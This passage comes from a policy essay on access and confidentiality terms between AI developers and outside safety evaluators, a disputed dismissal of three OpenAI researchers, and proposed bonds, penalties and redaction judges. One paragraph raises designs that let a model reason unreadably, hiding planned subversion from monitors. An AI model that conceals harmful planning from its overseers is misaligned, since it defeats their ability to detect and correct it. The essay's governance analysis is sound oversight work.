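OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there is a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Slack is also unusually hard to share because its messages would mix safety evidence with product plans, private remarks about colleagues and secrets unrelated to any claim under review. Evaluators would have to read much of this to find the relevant evidence.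 Letting them search for particular topics under supervision might be a reasonable compromise.

### What developers fear

The developers told Reuters that their main fear is that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. People move easily between these organisations. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, later joined OpenAI. His colleague there, Tomek Korbak, had earlier worked at Anthropic. Neither man was an embedded evaluator, and nobody has suggested that either carried secrets to his new employer. But an evaluator who spent four months reading OpenAI's training records could take a similar job elsewhere.

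Developers already accept the risk that their own staff, who know far more than an evaluator, will take confidential information to a competitor. That risk is therefore a better reason to limit what evaluators see than to keep them out. OpenAI's published protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which presumably limit how soon evaluators can work for rivals.

METR's position is harder because it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters reported that a bar on working inside two companies was under discussion. Evidently neither company insisted on applying it to METR as a whole, though METR could still assign different people to each company. It would then have to stop the two teams from discussing what they had seen, and neither developer could easily check that it did.

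Model architecture is the clearest example of why the two sides disagree. Some designs may let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. Such a design could be very valuable to a competitor, and it could also remove one of the best ways to notice that a model is planning something harmful. If a developer withheld the design from Apollo as intellectual property, Apollo might not be able to tell whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

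The developer could instead answer narrower questions for the evaluator, such as roughly how much of a model's reasoning is unreadable and whether that share has grown since the previous model, without explaining how the design works. A competitor would learn something from a published answer, but much less than from the design. Anthropic's exclusion of model architectures would be easier to defend if METR could get such answers.

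### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In September 2026, an article in The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a design of this kind. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to The Wall Street Journal, its security team called in three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with an outside AI safety researcher. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* identifies the outside researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, who had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three of its researchers on 1 October.

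OpenAI has confirmed that it dismissed three safety researchers after an internal investigation, but almost everything about the reasons is disputed. The company said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details publicly, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

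In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to The Information and say they don't know who did. They argue that the article undermined their attempt to get several companies to limit designs that make models harder to monitor.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. This contradicts OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear.

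Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had checked with his managers. Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she could open because of earlier recruiting work. According to the letter, she had asked OpenAI to remove this access, it failed to do so, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI hasn't published its own version of these events.

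The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have proof that it can't publish without revealing more secrets, or it may have punished people for contacts that their jobs required. The disappearing messages don't settle this, because careful security researchers and leakers might both use them. Their deletion also destroyed what could have been the best evidence either way. The researchers aren't certain of OpenAI's motive. Korbak believes OpenAI acted because of his warnings about monitoring, while Balesni later said that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation.

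Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage employees from speaking to evaluators. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to tell outsiders as little as possible. Wang said she feared employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening. Whistleblower laws protect some reports to government, but much of what an evaluator needs is ordinary technical explanation that reveals no lawbreaking or imminent danger.

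The three researchers had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. The November terms do this to some extent, because an employee on Apollo's approved list knows that the conversation is allowed. But the terms clearly discourage everyone else from having such conversations. The researchers had also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI did sign a new agreement with METR. Its scope was narrower than METR had wanted, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

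### No named penalty and no outside judge

Transluce's unusually full published list of its terms contains no bond, deposit or fixed penalty for misuse. None appears in the terms Apollo has made public or in press accounts of the other agreements. Public descriptions can omit parts of a contract, so the agreements may include ordinary remedies, such as a right to end access or to sue over a leak.

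The most obvious sanction against evaluators is the loss of future access. Transluce would lose no fee if OpenAI expelled it, but it depends on developers' cooperation for this kind of research, and other companies might also turn it away. A Transluce employee who had already decided to join a rival would care much less about losing access.

The descriptions contain just as little about breaches by the developer. If OpenAI removed a finding only because it was unfavourable, Apollo could tell the public that a redaction had weakened its report, but the published terms include no payment or other penalty. Publicity may be a fairly strong sanction for a company under investigation and in court. It works less well when the evaluator hopes for a second contract, as METR and Redwood's caution in drafting their Hugging Face report suggests.

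None of the published terms lets anyone outside OpenAI decide disputes over redactions. Transluce's terms come closest, allowing it to take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or to raise a concern with the committee directly. The committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, though Transluce calls it independent and it is probably more detached than a manager whose project the report criticises. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation, and the US Trade Commission and the courts decide such disputes without being a party to them.

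The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, including those on internal-only models, so its members can compare them with the published version and see what OpenAI removed. Transluce's terms don't require the members to tell anyone else about the removals.

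## How bonds, deposits and penalties could secure AI disclosure promises

No AI developer or evaluator is publicly known to have put up a bond behind a promise about confidential information. The arrangements described here are therefore untested, and the sums in them are illustrative. They are meant to add a stated penalty and a judge outside the developer, both of which the published agreements of 2026 lack.

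### Existing proposals

Most proposals to put money at risk in AI governance concern harm that models do to the public. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argued that developers should be liable up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault, for events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. They would have to insure that liability, as nuclear operators do, partly because a developer may not be able to pay for a catastrophe.

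Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors would put money into a separate company, and a developer would pay them 10 to 14 per cent of that sum each year. If a defined AI disaster happened, the money would go towards the damage. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, and say regulators could require such cover for a licence. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, suggest a similar scheme in which each developer defines in advance the outcome its bond covers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists catastrophe bonds among possible tools, along with government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by the developers.

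In these schemes, investors lose the money after a disaster, and the developer pays them more when the risk is higher. An evaluator that posted a bond would instead lose its own money if it broke the bond's terms.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) contains the closest existing proposal to a bonded promise, although the party making the promise is a country. The United States would place money, assets or computing power with a third party, and would forfeit them if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The paper calls the idea speculative and identifies three difficulties: when to return the assets, how large they must be, and how to stop a powerful depositor from seizing them. The first two also apply to companies, because a company could wait until it got its deposit back before breaking its promise, or could become so rich that losing the deposit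 would matter little.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes escrow for AI agents, where a third party holds money until agreed conditions are met. In one example, an agent must book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa without committing more than 2,000 or giving information to anyone but the consulate. Each action runs only if the agent first proves to a small checking program that the action complies with the contract. Once the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the system releases the money without anyone's approval. Software can enforce the contract's confidentiality rule because the agent acts only through the checker, but no such program controls whom an evaluator's staff talk to.

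### An evaluator's promise to keep secrets

A contract can name prohibited acts that leave evidence and set a penalty for each. If it only forbids an evaluator to "misuse" training records, a panel has very little to judge. In the running example, the evaluator must post $2 million when marked copies double the chance of attribution.

| Breach | Evidence | Forfeit |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate of deletion within 60 days | The missing certificate | $20,000 |
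| A confidential file on an unapproved device or account | Device and access logs | $100,000 |
| Knowing about a leak and not reporting it within a day | Messages and incident records | $500,000 |
| Betting on a secret in a prediction market | Dated trades | $1 million |
| Giving a secret to a rival, or using it in work for one | Marked passages, messages, testimony | $2 million |

Different sums for different breaches also make a court less likely to treat the whole schedule as a penalty. The row on prediction markets reflects a concern in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), which lists forecasting on public markets, when staff may have inside knowledge of the topic, among the easy ways to slip up. A bet is also much easier to prove than private advice to a rival.

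An evaluator's own precautions can supply much of the evidence about the source of a leak. At METR, only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see the model's answers, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". Monitoring software searches the logs from most of METR's platforms for unauthorised access. After a leak, records of who had access would shorten the list of suspects and could help an innocent evaluator show that it was not responsible.

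METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews each one. A badly drafted bond could end this practice, because a developer might demand the log and claim against the bond for every entry. The contract should let an evaluator record and promptly report a minor slip without forfeiting any money, and should impose forfeits only for slips the evaluator hid.

A panel of three could decide disputes. Each side would choose one member, and those two would choose a chair who had worked for neither side. A bank would hold the money and release it only on the panel's ruling. Reti and Weil suggest refining their own scheme so that a measurable event moves the funds into escrow, and the funds are paid out only after a court confirms liability. Under a similar rule here, the bank would keep the deposit past the usual return date if a marked passage appeared in a newspaper, but the panel would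 still have to find the evaluator responsible before the bank paid it out.

If a bond were forfeited, the developer would recover its proven costs, such as those of investigating. The rest would go to a fund that pays for AI evaluations and that neither side controls. Because of the rule against penalties, the parties would probably need English law or a statute to make this second payment enforceable.

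### A developer's promise of access and fair redaction

The evaluator can usually see when a developer breaks a promise of access. If the contract lists the models, records and employees that the developer must make available, with a date for each, a missing item is a breach that needs little proof. A daily forfeit suits this breach better than a lump sum because the developer can stop the loss at any time by providing the item. The developer should also have to state that the list is complete, so that hiding a record would be a breach too.

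Retaliation is hard to prove because it depends on motive, so the contract could presume it. If a developer reduced an evaluator's access in the year after an unfavourable draft, that would count as a breach unless the developer proved one of a few stated reasons, such as a security incident. The same presumption could protect employees who talk to evaluators through an approved process. A developer with good grounds for dismissing such an employee would show its evidence to the panel in private.

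The terms have to stay fixed from the day both sides sign. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released a model under its third level of safety measures without publicly defining the fourth, although its 2023 policy had committed it to doing so first. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had made the 2023 policy outdated, and later that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. Companies have good reasons to revise safety policies as they learn more, but a bond can't secure a promise that the developer is free to rewrite alone, because the developer could change the wording shortly before doing something that would have breached it.

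Anthropic's agreement with METR already contains part of a workable design for handling redactions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the permitted categories include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR has also compared a full text with a redacted one before. Its evidence for the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included a version of an Anthropic report with five passages that the public version lacks.

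The scheme still needs an independent judge who can order the developer to restore a redacted passage. The judge would read the full text in private, hear both sides and rule within ten business days on whether the passage fell into an agreed category for redaction. If it clearly didn't, the developer would forfeit money. A neutral body could assign the judge from an approved list, as Papyshev and colleagues suggest for auditors, so that developers couldn't pick a lenient one. Developers should pay for the judge through a fixed charge, so that the judge earns nothing extra by finding a breach.

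An official watchdog might eventually take on this role. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) compares the body the US was considering in July to Finra, an industry-funded regulator of US brokerage firms that gets its authority from a federal agency. The proposal left open how the new body would be funded. If AI companies funded it, they would need to have no say in who judged their redactions.

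The evaluator shouldn't receive the money the developer forfeits, because it would then have a reason to provoke refusals. It could instead get extra time and be reimbursed for its wasted expenses, with the rest going to the neutral fund.

### What $10 million means to each side

For a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, a $10 million bond is about 0.015 per cent of annual revenue, or roughly 80 minutes of revenue. Suppose publishing a finding would delay a launch and cost the developer $100 million. If wrongly redacting the finding carries an 80 per cent chance of losing the bond, the developer would need at least $125 million at stake to deter it. On its own, the $10 million bond would offset a gain of no more than $8 million.

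A bond set at 0.2 per cent of revenue would be $130 million for this developer. The bond would also grow with the company, so it would address Patell and Guest's concern about sums that become trivial. At the 8 per cent capital cost used earlier, it would cost the developer about $10 million a year, which it could easily afford.

The same $10 million bond could exclude a small nonprofit evaluator. Even if the evaluator could raise the money, tying it up would cost $0.8 million a year. Not every evaluator could pass this cost on to its clients. METR states on its website that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models.

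The size of each side's bond should depend on what that side could gain from a breach. The developer may stand to gain fifty times as much as the other side, so requiring equal bonds would work badly, even though it would look fair.

### A developer's promise not to build on a finding

Suppose a researcher tells a developer about a training method that makes models much better at finding software flaws. The developer promises to use the information only to test and protect its own models. Eight months later, it releases a model that is much better at this task. The developer may have broken its promise, but its staff may also have discovered the method independently or reached the same result in another way, and the model would look the same in each case.

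A developer's new ability is weak evidence that it misused a finding. Suppose 100 developers receive the same finding. Ten misuse it and gain the ability, while 45 of the 90 honest ones would have gained it anyway. Only 10 of the 55 developers with the ability, or 18 per cent, have then committed a breach. A panel that required a breach to be more likely than not would never find one on this evidence. Taking the bond whenever the ability appeared would punish 45 honest developers as well as the ten dishonest ones. If the bond were $10 million, an honest developer would expect to lose $5 million by accepting the finding, so it would do better not to read it.

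The contract can require records that help to tell these cases apart:

- Before opening the finding, the developer gives a neutral holder a digital fingerprint of a file describing its related research. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the file but would expose any later change to it.
- Only a named repair team may read the finding, and for a year its members may not work on improving the same ability.
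- An embedded evaluator may search the developer's training data for distinctive phrases that the researcher planted in the finding. This would detect copied text, though not a borrowed idea.

Suppose these records let four-fifths of the 45 honest developers with the new ability show how they reached it. The other nine would have no proof, and neither would the ten developers that misused the finding. The chance that a developer without proof had broken its promise would be 53 per cent, barely enough for a panel to act on, and taking the bond from all 19 would punish nine honest developers. If half of the dishonest developers could produce convincing false records, the chance would fall to 36 per cent.

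The penalty for missing records has to be as large as the penalty for proven misuse. Otherwise, a developer that had misused the finding could discard its logs and pay the smaller penalty. But a court might well consider $10 million, let alone $130 million, disproportionate to a failure to keep records. Separating staff also has a drawback, since the people best able to repair a weakness are often those who would know how to exploit it.

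The panel would need members who can read research records. The money should again go to the neutral fund, so that the researcher gains nothing by accusing a developer that made progress. A larger bond can't make up for the weak evidence, because it would also raise the cost to honest developers.

The researcher can often get better protection by disclosing in stages. The developer would first receive a test that shows whether its model has the weakness, and would learn the method only if the model failed.

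### Putting up less cash

A foundation or a government could fund a small evaluator's bond. The developer would know that the money existed, but the evaluator would have less incentive to keep its promise because a breach would forfeit someone else's money. The sponsor could restore some of that incentive by requiring the evaluator to contribute a small share, say $100,000 of a $2 million bond, and by refusing to sponsor it again after a breach. One fund could back ten such bonds with much less than $20 million, since the evaluators are unlikely to all forfeit at once. Evaluators could also own the fund jointly, like the proposed developers' mutual, which would give them a reason to check one another's security. With so few evaluators, however, one or two large forfeits could exhaust the fund.

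Insurance looks less promising. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of historical data the core challenge in insuring AI risks, and even less data exists on leaks by evaluators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but this concerns harm from AI products rather than leaks by evaluators. Insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, such as selling a secret, but could more plausibly cover the cost of investigating an accidental leak.

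The required bond could also increase with an evaluator's access. Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators, according to NDTV. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the highest tier also have employee-like access. If, for example, the lowest tier required no bond, the middle tier $100,000 and the highest $2 million, a new organisation could start without capital and build up a record. But a clean record is weak evidence when few breaches are discovered, and a dishonest evaluator could behave well until it reached the top tier.

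Patell and Guest suggest a way around the problem of when to return a deposit. The depositor could put up an asset it can keep using, such as AI chips in another country's data centre, which that country could seize after a breach. Accreditation has the same advantage for an evaluator, who benefits from it every day without tying up capital, while the accrediting body can revoke it at any time. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme for AI auditors, overseen by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation. They model it on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025), as introduced, dealt with the enrolment of AI auditors. Losing accreditation harms an evaluator only if developers or the law require evaluators to be accredited.

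Developers could also risk losing certification if they broke their promises. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, certify developers that opt in, and that certified developers receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. If certification also depended on honouring agreements with evaluators, a developer that hid a finding could lose legal protection worth far more than $10 million. However, victims of misuse would lose out even when a developer kept all its promises, because they couldn't sue it while it was certified.

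### Criticism, false claims and the price of a breach

An evaluator with $2 million at stake has a reason to leave out any sentence that might be confidential. The judge of redactions can remove much of that risk. If the evaluator submits a doubtful passage before publication and follows the ruling, it shouldn't lose money, even if the ruling later proves wrong. Telling readers whether important evidence is missing should also never count as a breach. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report* that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. However, staff can't consult a judge during an interview, so they may still speak more cautiously than they should.

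Lawful reports of danger need a separate exemption from penalties, wider than the existing immunity for trade secrets. The contract could name the agencies and lawyers to whom an evaluator's staff may report, cover dangers even when no law has been broken, and protect reasonable reports that turn out to be mistaken. The exemption should cover loss of accreditation as well as financial penalties. It needn't allow anyone to publish a dangerous method.

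Bonds could also favour large audit firms. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture could easily post a $10 million bond, while a nonprofit might have to withdraw even if it knew far more about pathogens. Sponsored bonds would narrow this gap, and the neutral fund could pay a small evaluator's legal costs in a dispute. Large firms also have more business to lose from a public finding of misuse, so a developer could reasonably ask them for a smaller bond, or none.

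If forfeited money goes to the neutral fund, a developer can't make money from a false claim, but it might still file one to distract an evaluator that is about to publish bad news. The panel could postpone its hearing until after publication. It could also require the developer to pay a $100,000 deposit, and keep it if the claim had no reasonable basis. A developer that loses a reasonable claim should get its deposit back, because honest developers will sometimes fail to prove a real leak.

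A company that earns $10 million in 80 minutes may come to regard a forfeit as a fee, as parents in Haifa may have done when day-care centers fined them for late pickups. The contract can require the developer to restore the passage or grant the access as well as pay, so that paying doesn't release it from its promise. This doesn't work for a leak, which nobody can undo. Forfeits could also double with each repeated breach, and the panel could publish its findings.

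### Which instrument suits which promise

Financial penalties and deposits are best suited to securing the developer's promise to give evaluators access and redact fairly, because the developer can afford a large deposit, the evaluator can usually see a breach, and a judge can order the developer to correct it. A revenue-linked deposit and an independent judge of redactions would add more to the 2026 agreements than a bond on evaluators.

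Losing accreditation is a better main penalty than forfeiting a bond for an evaluator that breaks a promise of secrecy. A small bond, funded by a sponsor, can back duties that an auditor can check, such as deleting files and reporting leaks. Neither penalty would reliably deter an employee who plans to leave for a rival, so developers would still need cooling-off periods and limits on what each person sees.

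Bonds, deposits and penalties are least suited to securing a developer's promise not to build on a finding. Researchers can protect themselves better by disclosing in stages and by withholding later warnings from a developer they distrust. A bond could secure the developer's duty to keep records, but even a developer with perfect records could have learned something from the finding that it would never have thought of alone.
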